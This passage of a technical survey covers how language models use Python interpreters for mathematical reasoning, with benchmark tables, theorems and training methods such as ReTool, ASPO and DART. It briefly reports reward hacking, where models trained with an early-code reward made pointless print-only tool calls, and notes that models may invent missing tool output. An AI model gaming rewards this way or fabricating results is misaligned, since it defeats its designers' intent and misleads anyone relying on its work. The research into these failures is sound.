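Code can also make the translation itself easier. Gao and colleagues looked at 20 questions about rows of coloured objects and found that the words the model wrote with low probability in chains of thought were often numbers and positions. In text, the model describes the rightmost of five objects as the fifth item and the rightmost of three as the third. In a program, it writes `objects[-1]` for a list of any length, and Python finds the last item, so the model does not have to count. As the number of objects grew, PAL stayed close to 100% correct while chain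 of thought became less accurate.

A model that writes code badly can lose accuracy by switching to programs. Gao and colleagues compared three OpenAI models that had learned mainly from ordinary language:

| Model | Chain of thought (%) | PAL (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-001 | 26.5 | 8.6 | −17.9 |
| text-davinci-002 | 46.9 | 65.8 | +18.9 |
| text-davinci-003 | 65.3 | 69.8 | +4.5 |

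The weakest model solved about two thirds fewer problems when it had to write programs instead of using chain of thought. The middle model gained the most, and the strongest gained less because it already did much better with chain of thought. Training on code was not enough either, since several open code models with up to 16 billion parameters solved only 8% to 13% of GSM8K when Chen and colleagues tested them with program of thoughts (PoT).

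Later models write much better code, but *ToolLibGen* (2025) reports that program of thoughts (PoT) still did not always outperform chain of thought in its tests. It concludes that a code interpreter alone is not sufficient. Answers improved when the tools contained methods useful for the problem.

### Occasional slips and calculations that nearly always fail

Running the program can correct calculation errors that majority voting usually can't. A vote over many samples removes a model's occasional slips because the wrong answers usually differ from one another while the right ones agree. But if the model gets a calculation wrong nearly every time, the right answer will rarely win the vote.

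Chen and colleagues took majority votes over 40 of Codex's answers to each question.

| Test | Method | One answer (%) | Vote over 40 answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Chain of thought | 63.1 | 78.0 |
| GSM8K | PoT | 71.6 | 80.0 |
| FinQA | Chain of thought | 40.4 | 44.4 |
| FinQA | PoT | 64.5 | 68.1 |

On GSM8K, voting shrank the advantage of programs from 8.5 points to 2.0. Python had mostly made answers more reliable there, and voting over 40 text solutions could nearly match that reliability using much more computation. Voting also removes occasional reasoning errors, so the smaller gap does not prove that arithmetic slips caused the whole difference.

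On FinQA, a set of questions about financial reports, the gap hardly changed, from 24.1 points with one answer to 23.7 after the vote. The numbers in these questions are large, and Codex seems to have miscalculated so consistently that more attempts helped little. On such questions, the interpreter produced answers that the model would rarely have reached without it.

### Can a tool make new answers possible?

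Lin and Xu (2025), in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, tried to prove that a tool extends what a model can do. They studied tool-integrated reasoning, in which text, code and the results of running the code alternate over several turns. Their argument uses the idea of a model's support, the set of all replies that the model has any chance of producing:

supp(p) = {y : p(y | x) > 0}

Here x is the question, y is a complete reply including any tool results, and p(y | x) is the probability that the model produces y. The empirical support leaves out replies whose probability is below some threshold ε:

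supp_ε(p) = {y : p(y | x) ≥ ε}

A reply with a probability of one in a million is in the support, but 256 samples would include it only about 0.03% of the time. With ε set at 0.001, it is outside the empirical support.

The support also limits what a model can learn from its own answers. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model samples answers and an automatic check rewards the correct ones. If the model never samples a correct answer, there is nothing to reward. Lin and Xu start from an earlier theorem that a text-only model trained this way stays within the support of the model it started from. They argue that a tool removes this limit.

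Their own theorem states that, for some threshold and some family of problems, the empirical support of a text-only model is a strict subset of that of the same model with a tool. This means the model with the tool can produce every reply that the text-only model can, and some that it can't. The proof has two parts.

1. **Nothing is lost.** The tool-using model can write anything that the text-only model can write, by never calling the tool.
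2. **Something is gained.** Suppose that a solution needs the value H(x), where H is a random oracle. This is an imaginary black box that returns a random string of m bits for each new input, and the same string whenever that input comes up again. A model with access to H can look the value up. A model without access has to guess, and succeeds with probability 2⁻ᵐ.

If y* is a correct reply that contains H(x), p is the model with the tool and q is the model without it, then

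q(y* | x) = p(y* | x) · 2⁻ᵐ.

With m = 20, a guess succeeds about once in a million attempts. If the tool-using model produces y* half the time, the text-only model produces it about once in two million attempts. At a threshold of 0.001, y* is then in the empirical support of the tool-using model but not in that of the text-only model.

The proof has a gap. It shows that adding a tool removes no solutions from the ordinary support, but the theorem is about the empirical support. Suppose a text-only model writes a certain solution with probability 0.010, and the threshold for the empirical support is 0.008. If the tool-using model calls its tool half the time and otherwise behaves like the text-only model, it writes that solution with probability 0.005. This is below the threshold, so the solution is no longer in the empirical support, even though the model could still write it.

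The theorem does not hold for the ordinary support either, because a lucky guess has a small but positive probability, which puts y* in the ordinary support of both models. The guessing argument does show that a tool can make a correct reply likely when it would otherwise be extremely unlikely. It does not show that the tool-using model keeps everything else the model without the tool can do.

A random oracle also differs from a typical mathematics problem. Its outputs are random, so reasoning cannot produce them, and Python could not compute them without access to the oracle. The answer to a mathematics problem follows from the question, so a text-only model can in principle work it out. Lin and Xu describe the oracle as an idealised version of functions such as SHA-256, which turns any input into a scrambled string of 256 bits. But SHA-256 is a published procedure, and a model could carry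 it out in text if it had enough space and made no mistakes. The oracle more closely resembles a search engine or a database, which holds facts that are not in the question.

### The cost of writing a calculation out

Lin and Xu have another argument that fits mathematics better. It is about the number of tokens a calculation takes. They give the example of a check that the solver has to repeat for every whole number up to N. In Python, this takes two lines:

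```python
for i in range(N):
    check(i)
```

The program takes a few dozen tokens, including the definition of the check, whether N is ten or ten million. A model working in text has to write "for n = 1, I perform the check", then the same for n = 2, and so on, so the number of tokens grows in proportion to N. At ten tokens per check, ten million checks would take 100 million tokens. Lin and Xu limited replies to 16,384 tokens in their experiments, enough for about 1,600 such checks.

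They turn this into a theorem by grouping replies that solve a problem with the same core algorithm into one strategy. A strategy is in a model's feasible support under a budget of B tokens if the model has some chance of writing a reply that carries it out in at most B tokens, including the question and everything that passes to and from the tool. They prove that, for any budget, there are problems large enough that some strategy is in the feasible support only if the model has the tool. The printed statement reverses the order, as though one problem size would work for every budget, but in the proof they choose the size after the budget, which is sound on this point.

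The theorem is about strategies for solving a problem, and a problem may have several. A program can add up the whole numbers from 1 to ten million with a loop. A text-only model cannot write out ten million additions, but it can use the formula N(N + 1)/2 to get 50,000,005,000,000 in one line. The interpreter helps most when there is no such shortcut or the model does not find it.

The budget also counts only tokens, so a loop that would run for a thousand years can take as few to write as one that finishes in a second. In Lin and Xu's example, Python solves a system of 1,000 equations with 1,000 unknowns with a single command, but the program is short only if the coefficients are already in a file or follow a simple rule. If the question lists all one million of them, the model has to copy them into the program. This still takes far fewer tokens than solving the system by hand, where the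 number of operations grows with the cube of the number of equations.

Measured reply lengths are roughly consistent with this argument. In *Towards Effective Code-Integrated Reasoning*, Bai, Min and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to use Python. On three sets of competition problems, it averaged 34.4% accuracy with replies of about 1,700 tokens. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which writes long chains of thought in text, averaged 44.7% with about 13,800 tokens, roughly eight times as many. The models' training also differed in other ways, so the interpreter may not account for all of the difference in length.

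### Comparing models over many attempts

If a tool only made a model more reliable, a text-only model should catch up given enough attempts. Lin and Xu tested this by sampling up to 256 answers per problem. They trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, to reason with a Python interpreter, using reinforcement learning on 10,000 problems. They then tested it on AIME exams from two years and on 512 of the hardest Omni-MATH problems whose answers software can mark. Each cell in the table gives the text-only score followed by the score with Python, in percent.

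| Test | Pass@1 | Pass@16 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 63.3 / 78.3 | 83.1 / 90.2 | 90.0 / 96.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 51.8 / 68.4 | 76.1 / 91.2 | 86.7 / 96.7 |
| Omni-MATH, 512 problems | 35.9 / 51.3 | 55.7 / 72.3 | 68.4 / 82.0 |

On Omni-MATH, the text-only model was 15 points behind the tool-using model with one attempt and still 14 points behind with 256. With 256 attempts each, the tool-using model solved about 79 problems that the text-only model never solved, and failed on about nine that the text-only model solved at least once. These counts assume that the reported figures, 15.4% and 1.8%, are percentages of all 512 problems. Some of the nine failures may be bad luck, but the gap in the proof would also allow them.

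The AIME results are weaker evidence. Each year's contest has 30 problems across its two versions, so the differences at 256 attempts amount to two problems in 2024 and three in 2025. With that many attempts, a model can also be right by luck. Guessing random whole numbers from 0 to 999 would produce a problem's correct answer at least once in 256 tries about 23% of the time.

A more serious problem is that the two models apparently differ in training as well as in the tool. In the pass@k comparison, Lin and Xu label the tool-using model "RL trained" and the text-only one "Qwen3 8B", so the text-only model seems to be the original, without the extra reinforcement learning. They did train a text-only version of Qwen3-8B this way, and they plot its accuracy during training, but the pass@k comparison does not seem to include it. Part of the 15-point difference at one attempt may therefore come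 from training.

This matters less at 256 attempts. Lin and Xu cite earlier findings that reinforcement learning makes a text-only model better on the first attempt but can leave it behind the original model when both have many attempts. If so, the original model is the harder one to beat at the right-hand end of the table. But the limit of 16,384 tokens per reply may have hurt the text-only model by cutting off some of its answers. When Bai and colleagues capped Qwen3-8B at 10,000 tokens, its replies to AIME 2024 averaged about 9,300, so many of them probably reached the cap.

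Bai and colleagues separated the effect of the tool from that of the training more cleanly. They tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B before and after reinforcement learning with Python, each time with and without a working interpreter. On AIME and on OlymMATH, a set of olympiad-level problems, pass@k (the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts) was significantly higher with code than without. With many attempts, the model from before reinforcement learning, using Python, did best of the four combinations. The tool therefore extended the range of problems the model could sometimes solve, even without reinforcement learning to use it.

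This result also weakens one of Lin and Xu's conclusions. Because their trained model's curve stays above the text-only curve up to 256 attempts, they conclude that training with a tool avoids the usual loss of range. But they did not plot an untrained model with a tool, and in the tests by Bai and colleagues such a model overtook the trained one, as untrained text-only models have done in earlier work.

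The trained model got much worse when Bai and colleagues took the interpreter away. But it had learned to rely on running code, so the drop does not show how well it could have learned to work in text. The right comparison would be a model trained for the same time in text alone, which was not among the four.

### Problems that are not mainly calculation

An interpreter can help even on problems that are poorly suited to a standard algorithm. Lin and Xu tested this by having Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro rate each of the 512 Omni-MATH problems from 1 (computation cannot solve it) to 5 (a textbook case for an algorithm). The tool-using model had its largest lead on problems with high ratings, but with 256 attempts it was still about 9 points ahead on those rated 2.5 or lower.

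Gemini's ratings may understate how much computation can help, because its input included the idea behind each problem's solution. If that solution was an elegant argument, Gemini could give the problem a low rating even though a numerical search would also find the answer. The text-only model was again apparently the untrained one. Still, there are plausible ways for code to help with low-rated problems, and Lin and Xu found examples in the model's replies.

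One problem concerns polygons with m sides of length a and n sides of length b that fit inside a circle of radius a + b. The question is how many pairs (m, n), with both numbers at most 100, allow such a polygon with a and b different. The model first used geometry to turn this into an equation, with x standing for a/(a + b):

m · arcsin(x/2) + n · arcsin((1 − x)/2) = π

The model then wrote a program that checks whether the equation has a suitable solution for each of the 10,000 pairs. The program returned the correct answer, 940. The equation was useful to the model only because Python could test every pair, although Python did not find the equation.

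In another problem, the model had to find the largest number λ for which a statement about the roots of two cubic polynomials always holds. An easy special case suggested √3. The model used Python to find the roots of several other polynomials, found nothing that contradicted √3, and went back to algebra to justify it. The program made this check quick. Solving each cubic in text would have been slow and error-prone, and the model might not have tried.

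Running code also produces error messages, which a model cannot get from its own text. Bai and colleagues examined 345 correct replies to AIME problems and found that 39.4% contained some code that failed to run. They suggest that the errors led the model to reconsider its work. In about 5% of the correct replies, earlier code failed but the last piece ran. In about a third of the correct replies, the last piece failed too, so the model must have reached the right answer in some other way.

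Bai and colleagues found that code brought large improvements in algebra, number theory and combinatorics but only marginal ones in geometry, both before and after training. In 2022, Chen and colleagues had found the same pattern on multiple-choice questions. A program can work out lengths and angles, but the model must first describe the figure correctly with coordinates or equations, or the program will do its calculations for a different figure.

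### Longer calculations

Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026), in *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, built a puzzle in which the amount of calculation can grow while the method stays the same. Each row of data has twelve positions, each holding a zero or a one. The puzzle also has a list of rules, each with an on-off switch and three of the twelve positions. A rule fires if its switch is on and all three of its positions hold a one. The row's result is 1 if an odd number of rules fire and 0 otherwise.

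The model receives the first rules on the list and 32 rows of data, and has to find the three positions of the next rule, whose switch is on in every row. All later rules are switched off. The solution takes three steps:

1. For each row, count how many of the known rules fire.
2. Pick out the rows where this count does not explain the result. If two known rules fire, for example, the result should be 0. If it is 1, the unknown rule must have fired too.
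3. Find the positions that hold a one in all of these rows. With enough rows, only the three positions of the unknown rule remain.

There are 220 possible answers, so a guess is right 0.45% of the time. Each extra known rule requires more counting but no more data. Koplow and colleagues call the number of known rules the depth, and tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 at three depths. The table gives correct answers out of completed attempts.

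| Depth | Sol, text only | Sol, with code | Opus, text only | Opus, with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 127 | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 3 of 100 | 49 of 50 |
| 255 | 1 of 100 | 44 of 46 | 0 of 100 | 49 of 50 |

Four more of Sol's attempts with code at depth 255 ended in server errors. Even if these count as failures, its accuracy with code is 88%, compared with 1% in text. There were few attempts, but the differences are far too large to be due to chance.

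Compounding errors are a likely reason for the collapse. At depth 255, a solver has to check 255 rules in each of 32 rows, for a total of 8,160 checks. About half are trivial because the rule's switch is off. If a model gets each of the other 4,080 right 99.9% of the time, it has less than a 2% chance of making no mistakes. This is only a rough guide, because some mistakes would do no harm. Writing out the work would also take over 80,000 tokens if each of those 4,080 checks took 20.

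Length alone does not explain the failures of smaller models. Depth 31 requires only 992 checks, which would take about 20,000 tokens at the same rate. Koplow and colleagues gave a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters a context of 81,920 tokens, and at that depth it still performed at close to chance level without tools but was nearly perfect with code.

They then tested whether having the program helped when the models could not run it. After models with 30 billion and 4 billion parameters had each solved a puzzle with code at depth 31, the researchers left the working program and its output in view but switched off the interpreter. They gave each model new data for the next rule and allowed up to three revisions of its answer. Accuracy was between 0% and 0.4%, no better than guessing. The models could not carry out the correct method they had been shown. Tong and colleagues found the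 same thing with simulated code, in a less extreme form.

Being able to run code more than once mainly helped the weaker model. At depth 127, the larger Qwen3 model often solved the puzzle with one run, while the smaller one needed several rounds of running and correcting its program to solve it reliably.

Koplow and colleagues present the puzzle as a test of reasoning about problems unlike those in the training data. With an interpreter, the model needs to write only one short program, which works at both depth 15 and depth 255. The results show that these models can find the method but cannot carry out many steps of it without running code. Few ordinary mathematics problems consist almost entirely of repeated checking, and the depth at which accuracy drops sharply will differ from task to task.

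Running code can help with problems that require searching through many combinations. On the 329 combinatorial problems in *MathConstraint* (2026), access to Python raised the accuracy of Anthropic's Claude 4.6 Sonnet from 18.5% to 70.5%. Other models gained less, some only modestly. Models gained most when they could turn the conditions in the question into a program that searches for a solution.

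## Training models to reason and run code in turns

In PAL, the model writes one program and never receives the result. In tool-integrated reasoning, software passes each result back to the model, which can use it to plan the next step, repair a program that crashed or write another one. The 2025 survey *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* describes tool-integrated reasoning as a baseline feature of advanced models. Researchers first trained models to work this way by having them imitate recorded solutions, and later by using reinforcement learning.

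### The loop

Gou, Shao and colleagues (2023), in *ToRA*, used a loop that later systems have largely kept:

1. The model writes some reasoning in ordinary language.
2. It writes a block of code and a marker that closes the block.
3. Software detects the marker, pauses the model and sends the code to an interpreter.
4. The interpreter runs the code, and the software inserts the output or error message into the text.
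5. The model continues from the longer text. It either writes more code or gives a final answer in an agreed format, which ends the loop.

An example from Feng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *ReTool*, shows how an error message can lead to a correction. The problem involves coins of 1, 10 and 25 cents. A "greedy" method always takes the largest coin that fits, and the question is for how many amounts from 1 to 1,000 cents it uses the fewest possible coins. The model wrote a test that contained these lines:

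```python
for N in N_values:
    greedy_result = greedy(N)
```

The program did not define `greedy`, so Python returned an error:

```
NameError: name 'greedy' is not defined
```

The model then wrote that the functions had to be defined in the same scope, and produced a new program that included the missing definition and ran. For 42 cents it returned (9, 6), because the greedy method uses nine coins (25 + 10 + seven 1s) where six are enough (four 10s and two 1s). The program had tested only a handful of amounts, so the model still had to count over all 1,000 amounts. The correct answer is 610.

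In another of Feng and colleagues' examples, the model must find the greatest four-digit number that becomes a multiple of 7 whichever digit is changed to 1. Working in text, the model answered 5,624. That number has the required property, but so does 5,694, because 2 and 9 leave the same remainder when divided by 7. The model had overlooked the larger number, although Feng and colleagues present this as a case of error-prone calculation. After training, the model searched through the digits with a program and found 5,694.

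### Imitating recorded solutions

Few written solutions alternate between text, code and output, so Gou and colleagues had GPT-4 produce them. They ran its code and kept about 16,000 solutions that reached the right answer. These covered 98.2% of the training questions in GSM8K and 83.1% of those in MATH. They fine-tuned Meta's open models LLaMA-2 and CodeLLaMA to reproduce the text and code.

Most problems had only one recorded solution, so a model saw few alternatives in training. Gou and colleagues therefore sampled 64 more solutions per problem from the fine-tuned models and kept the correct ones. They also cut wrong solutions off partway and had a larger model finish them correctly. Training on up to four of these extra solutions per problem raised accuracy on MATH by about 4 points.

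The resulting 34-billion-parameter model solved 50.8% of MATH. GPT-4 solved 42.5% with chain of thought and 51.8% with PAL. To isolate the effect of the format, Gou and colleagues trained LLaMA-2 on equal amounts of data in three styles. Training on alternating text and code beat training on text alone by 29.0 points and training on programs alone by 6.7 points.

The trained models ran code only 1.02 times per problem on average, so repeated runs probably explain little of that 6.7-point lead. The models could also reason in text before writing the program and interpret its output afterwards, whereas a model that writes only a program can do neither.

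*When to Trust Tools?* (2026) points out that imitation ties a model to the patterns of tool use in its training data, so the model often fails to adapt its strategy to the difficulty of a problem.

### Rewarding correct answers

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model can also run code while it writes its sample replies. The training algorithm converts each reply's reward into an advantage, which is positive if the reply did better than expected and negative if it did worse. It then raises or lowers the probability of the tokens the model wrote in that reply accordingly.

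Feng and colleagues began with a short imitation stage. They replaced hand calculations in written solutions with code and its output, and discarded any solutions that no longer reached the right answer. Training on the rest raised Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model, from 26.7% to 40.9% on AIME 2024. Reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, then raised it to 67.0%. A text-only version with its own imitation stage reached 40.0%, although it trained for 1,080 steps and the code-using version for 400.

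*ToRL* (2025) skips the imitation stage and applies reinforcement learning directly to base models, which have only been trained to predict text. *SimpleTIR* (2025) also starts from a base model. The table gives accuracy on AIME 2024.

| Method | Starting model | Text-only comparison (%) | With Python (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReTool, by Feng and colleagues | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 40.0 | 67.0 | 27.0 |
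| *ToRL* | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | about 29 | 43.3 | 14 |
| *SimpleTIR* | Qwen2.5-7B | 22.1 | 50.5 | 28.4 |

All three gains are large, but AIME is a small test and the scores depend on how researchers run it. When Bai and colleagues tested the 7-billion-parameter ToRL model, averaging over 16 answers per problem, it scored 37.9% instead of 43.3%. Differences of a few points between methods from different papers are therefore weak evidence that one method is better.

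Training also changed how Feng and colleagues' model used code. By the end, nearly 98% of its replies contained code, and the programs were about five times as long and came earlier in the reply. The average reply shrank from about 10,000 tokens to 6,000, which Feng and colleagues attribute to code replacing long written calculations.

Feng and colleagues gave no reward for code that runs, partly to avoid reward hacking, in which a model earns reward without doing what its designers wanted. THOR, a method described in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), does reward successful execution at each step, along with a correct final answer. Bai and colleagues' results suggest that successful execution is only a weak sign of a correct solution. Many of their model's correct replies contained code that failed, and in 36.0% of its wrong replies all the code ran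 without errors.

### Leaving out the interpreter's output

A reply in this kind of training contains tokens from two sources, the model and the interpreter. Feng and colleagues and Bai and colleagues both leave the interpreter's tokens out of the loss, which researchers call masking. In simplified form, training tries to increase

Σ mₜ · A · log p(token t | the question and everything before token t)

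Here A is the advantage of the reply, and p is the probability the model gives a token. The mask mₜ is 1 for tokens the model wrote and 0 for those the interpreter returned. The interpreter's output stays in the text, so it still influences what the model writes next.

Without the mask, training would treat Python's output as though the model had written it, which would not teach the model to write better programs. If a correct reply contained the output 540, the model would become more likely to write 540 itself at that point. If a program correctly returned 540 but the model then misread the question and got the answer wrong, training would make the correct output less probable.

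Masking the interpreter's tokens may matter less when a model imitates recorded solutions. *Teaching Language Models to Think in Code* (Hwang, Lee and Kang, 2026) found no significant difference in that setting between training on those tokens and masking them. All the recorded solutions are correct, so training never lowers the probability of a correct output.

### Why training over several turns becomes unstable

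Masking interpreter output does not remove its effect on the tokens the model generates. *SimpleTIR* reports that this output, which differs from the text a model normally writes, leads the model to generate tokens to which it gives a low probability. These tokens produce large gradients, which training uses to adjust the parameters, and accuracy can collapse.

The size of the effect follows from how a model computes probabilities. It first gives every possible token a raw score and then converts the scores into probabilities. If p is the probability of the chosen token, the gradient of log p with respect to that token's score is

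1 − p.

A token's effect on a training update scales with one minus its probability. This factor is 0.01 for a token with a probability of 0.99 and 99 times as large, 0.99, for a token with a probability of 0.01. A few unlikely tokens can therefore outweigh many ordinary ones in an update, and the disturbance can grow over several turns because each turn builds on the text of earlier ones.

*SimpleTIR* deals with this by excluding from the update any reply that contains a turn with neither code nor a final answer. Such a turn is presumably an easily detected sign that the reply has gone off course, but the filter also discards any good reasoning in that reply.

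Bai and colleagues identify two further causes. One is a poorly defined signal for running code. Some systems run a program only after the model writes a certain stop marker, so the program fails to run if the model omits it. Bai and colleagues instead run code as soon as software detects a complete block. The other cause is a fixed limit on the number of runs, which encourages the model to settle early on a narrow set of habits. Bai and colleagues raised the limit from two runs to four during training. They also removed a penalty for moving away from the original model and a bonus for randomness, which can become excessive when tool output adds noise.

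### A bonus for early code

Models trained only on correct answers often do most of their reasoning in text and call the interpreter near the end. Lin and Xu wanted to encourage earlier calls, so that the model could use code to explore a problem. They first added a small bonus to the reward for correct answers that used code early and subtracted a small amount for those that used it late. Training became unstable and the reward collapsed.

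The cause was the way the algorithm computes advantages. Lin and Xu used a variant of group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several replies to each question and compares them with one another:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose that four replies are all correct and that, with the bonus, they earn 1.1, 1.05, 0.95 and 0.9. These numbers are invented for illustration. The mean is 1.0 and the standard deviation is about 0.079, which gives these advantages:

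| Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|
| 1.1 | +1.26 |
| 1.05 | +0.63 |
| 0.95 | −0.63 |
| 0.9 | −1.26 |

The last two replies are correct, but training makes them less probable because their code came later than average. Shrinking the bonus does not help, because the standard deviation shrinks along with the differences between rewards. Rewards of 1.01, 1.005, 0.995 and 0.99 give exactly the same advantages. Without a bonus, a group with two correct and two wrong answers has rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0, and advantages of +1 and −1. The algorithm can therefore penalise a correct answer with late code more heavily than a wrong answer in such a group.

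Lin and Xu's solution, Advantage Shaping Policy Optimization (ASPO), first computes the advantage from correctness alone and then adjusts it. For a correct reply that contains code,

new advantage = A + clip(δ · (s − mean s) / mean L, −kA, +kA)

where A is the advantage for correctness, s is the position of the first code call, and L is the length of the reply. Both means cover only the correct replies with code in the group. The coefficient δ is negative, so early calls raise the advantage. The clip function keeps the adjustment between −kA and +kA, and k is below 1, so a correct reply with a positive advantage always keeps one.

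For example, suppose a group has two correct and two wrong replies, so that A = 1 for the correct ones. The correct replies make their first code calls at tokens 2,000 and 6,000, and their average length is 8,000 tokens. With Lin and Xu's milder settings, δ = −2 and k = 0.7, the adjustments are +0.5 and −0.5. The new advantages are 1.5 and 0.5, so training reinforces both replies but favours the one with earlier code. If every reply in a group is correct, both A and the adjustment are 0, so the case that caused the trouble no longer affects training.

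With ASPO, the first code call on AIME 2025 came at about token 1,000 on average, down from about token 4,000, and the number of code rounds per problem rose from 1.3 to 3.3. On one hard problem, the median number of calls rose from 2 to 13. Lin and Xu had hoped that earlier code would open up new ways of solving problems, but accuracy on this test did not change measurably.

### Code that only confirms a finished answer

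If a model has already worked out the answer in text, running a program to confirm it adds a check but no new calculation. Hwang and colleagues describe this as a recurring fault of models that alternate between text and code. They also give examples in which the model makes an arithmetic mistake in text and copies the wrong number into its program, where Python cannot detect it. In others, the model describes an algorithm step by step in English and then repeats the same steps in Python.

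Hwang and colleagues' method, THINC, limits ordinary reasoning to a short plan at the beginning. The model then writes a series of programs with brief comments in the code, using each output to decide on the next program. The researchers collected 12,200 solutions in this form from a larger model. They kept only correct solutions that had at least three programs, all of which ran, and less than half of their tokens in the plan. They then trained two small Qwen3 models by imitation and reinforcement learning.

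The table shows average accuracy on five sets of competition problems. All the models in it start from Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, which has 4 billion parameters.

| Model | Correct (%) |
|---|---|
| Original model, text only | 65.0 |
| Original model, prompted to use Python | 62.6 |
| THINC after imitation only | 48.1 |
| ASTER, which alternates text and code | 73.8 |
| THINC after reinforcement learning | 78.1 |

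Access to Python did not help the original model, and imitating the new format made it much worse. The improvement came from reinforcement learning, which added 30 points. THINC made fewer calls than ASTER, the closest comparison because its training was similar, averaging 6.1 per problem against 11.1. It also scored about 4 points higher, but each average score has a margin of error of more than 4 points, so the advantage of the format itself is uncertain.

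Hwang and colleagues also report that 99.2% of THINC's final answers appear in the output of some program, compared with 88.4% for the ReTool model. A program that only confirms a result from the text would print the same number, so these figures do not show that the programs found the answers.

Much of the work in their own example is checking. The problem is to count the integers up to 100 that equal a + b + ab for two different positive integers a and b. The model's plan rewrites the expression as (a + 1)(b + 1) − 1, and its first program tries all pairs and finds 70, the correct answer. The next four programs check this answer by revising the loop, counting odd and even values, recounting with the rewritten expression, and listing the 30 missing numbers.

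The format seems to help models recover from errors. When the first three programs in a reply all failed, THINC still reached the right answer in at least 64% of cases. After five failures in a row, THINC reached the right answer in 33.3% of cases and ASTER in 18.5%. The models did not necessarily fail on the same problems, so differences in problem difficulty may explain part of the gap.

### Separating writing code from running it

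In the usual loop, every block of code runs as soon as the model finishes it, even if the block only defines a function and prints nothing. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* that this interrupts the model's reasoning and can lead it to invent a result in place of the missing output. Running each block immediately also makes the model more likely to wait and write one complete program at the end, often just to check an answer.

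One method lets the model write several pieces of code with text in between. Software waits until the model writes a special token, then joins all the pieces and runs them together. In a sample of 768 replies from Qwen3-8B, unexpected output interrupted 4.98% under the usual arrangement and 0.68% under the new one. GPT-5.5 classified the replies, and the researchers checked a tenth of them by hand.

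Ordinarily, a model decides whether to run code in the same step as it chooses among all the other tokens in its vocabulary. The training algorithm, IH-GRPO, adds a term to the loss that makes training behave approximately as if the model first decided whether to run its code and, if it did not, then chose the next token, without requiring a second model.

Across six sets of mathematics problems, IH-GRPO scored higher than the best competing method by 1.87 points with Qwen3-1.7B, 2.16 with Qwen3-4B and 2.53 with Qwen3-8B. Delaying execution without the new loss term raised the SimpleTIR method's average from 41.9% to 44.6% on the smallest model, but lowered that of another algorithm, DAPO, from 44.8% to 41.6%. Wang and colleagues ran all these tests with the models' long reasoning mode switched off.

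### Finding places for code in a long chain of thought

Reasoning models write thousands of tokens before answering and rarely call a tool while doing so. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery and Reinforcement of Tool-Integrated Reasoning Chains via Rollout Trees*, found that instructions to use Python affected only the final answer section. Reinforcement learning could not correct this because the model almost never wrote code in its reasoning, so there was almost nothing to reward.

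Their method, DART, creates such examples by branching off from the model's own reasoning:

1. The model writes two ordinary replies to a question.
2. Software looks for places at the end of a clause where the model is most uncertain about the next token.
3. At one of these places, it inserts a short hint that ends with the opening of a code block, so the model has to write code.
4. The interpreter runs the code, and the model continues to an answer. The model does this twice from the same place.
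5. Two more rounds of branching bring the total to eight replies.

The replies form a tree, in which branches share the text that comes before they split. The value r of a segment is the share of correct answers among the replies that pass through it, and its advantage is

A = (r − r of the whole tree) + (r − r of the preceding segment).

Suppose half of the eight replies are correct. At one branching point, the original text continuation leads to a wrong answer and both continuations with code lead to right ones, so the shared text before them has a value of 2/3. Each code continuation gets (1 − 1/2) + (1 − 2/3) ≈ 0.83, and the text continuation gets (0 − 1/2) + (0 − 2/3) ≈ −1.17. Training thus rewards code at the point where it led to a right answer and text did not. The finished model answers questions without hints.

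With Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, DART scored 73.5% on AIME 2024, compared with 69.2% after reinforcement learning in text alone. On AIME 2025, it scored 65.6%, compared with 61.5%. Li and colleagues also report that the share of training questions solved only by replies with code rose from 36% to about 60%. This figure is biased towards code because six of the eight replies contain it.

Li and colleagues also trained models with an early-code reward based on Lin and Xu's work. They found many pointless calls, such as a program with a single print statement, which they attribute to reward hacking. Lin and Xu had looked for such calls in their ASPO models' replies and found none. Li and colleagues do not make clear whether they used ASPO or the simple bonus that it replaced. On Qwen3-8B, the early-code reward still scored higher than DART on AIME 2025, at 61.1% against 57.6%.

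### Habits of models that use code well

Payoungkhamdee, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Extrinsic and Intrinsic Properties for Effective Reasoning with Code Interpreter*, compared how three models of similar size use an interpreter on puzzles and mathematics problems. Qwen3-8B solved 66.5% of them, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 36.2% and Llama3.1-8B-Instruct 10.3%. Another language model labelled the behaviours in their replies. Qwen3-8B checked its results and worked backward from the goal in at least 96% of replies. It switched to a new approach after one failed in 44% of replies, compared with 9% and 7% for the weaker models.

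Payoungkhamdee and colleagues tested whether these habits cause success by teaching them to models, since the three models compared also differ in many other ways. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrite the ReTool training solutions to include more of the habits, and then trained models by imitation and reinforcement learning. The table shows average accuracy on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and 500 problems from MATH.

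| Model | ReTool training (%) | With the habits added (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 44.7 | 49.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct | 51.6 | 52.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 74.0 | 65.6 |

Qwen3-8B already had these habits, and training on the rewritten solutions made it worse. Its replies became much shorter after the imitation stage, and after reinforcement learning it used words such as "wait" and "check" less often than the version given standard ReTool training. When Payoungkhamdee and colleagues gave the imitation training to Qwen3-8B-Base, which lacks the later training in reasoning, the added habits improved its scores on both AIME exams. Imitation may help a model that lacks these habits but disrupt one that has already learned to reason at length.

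## How much tools add for current models

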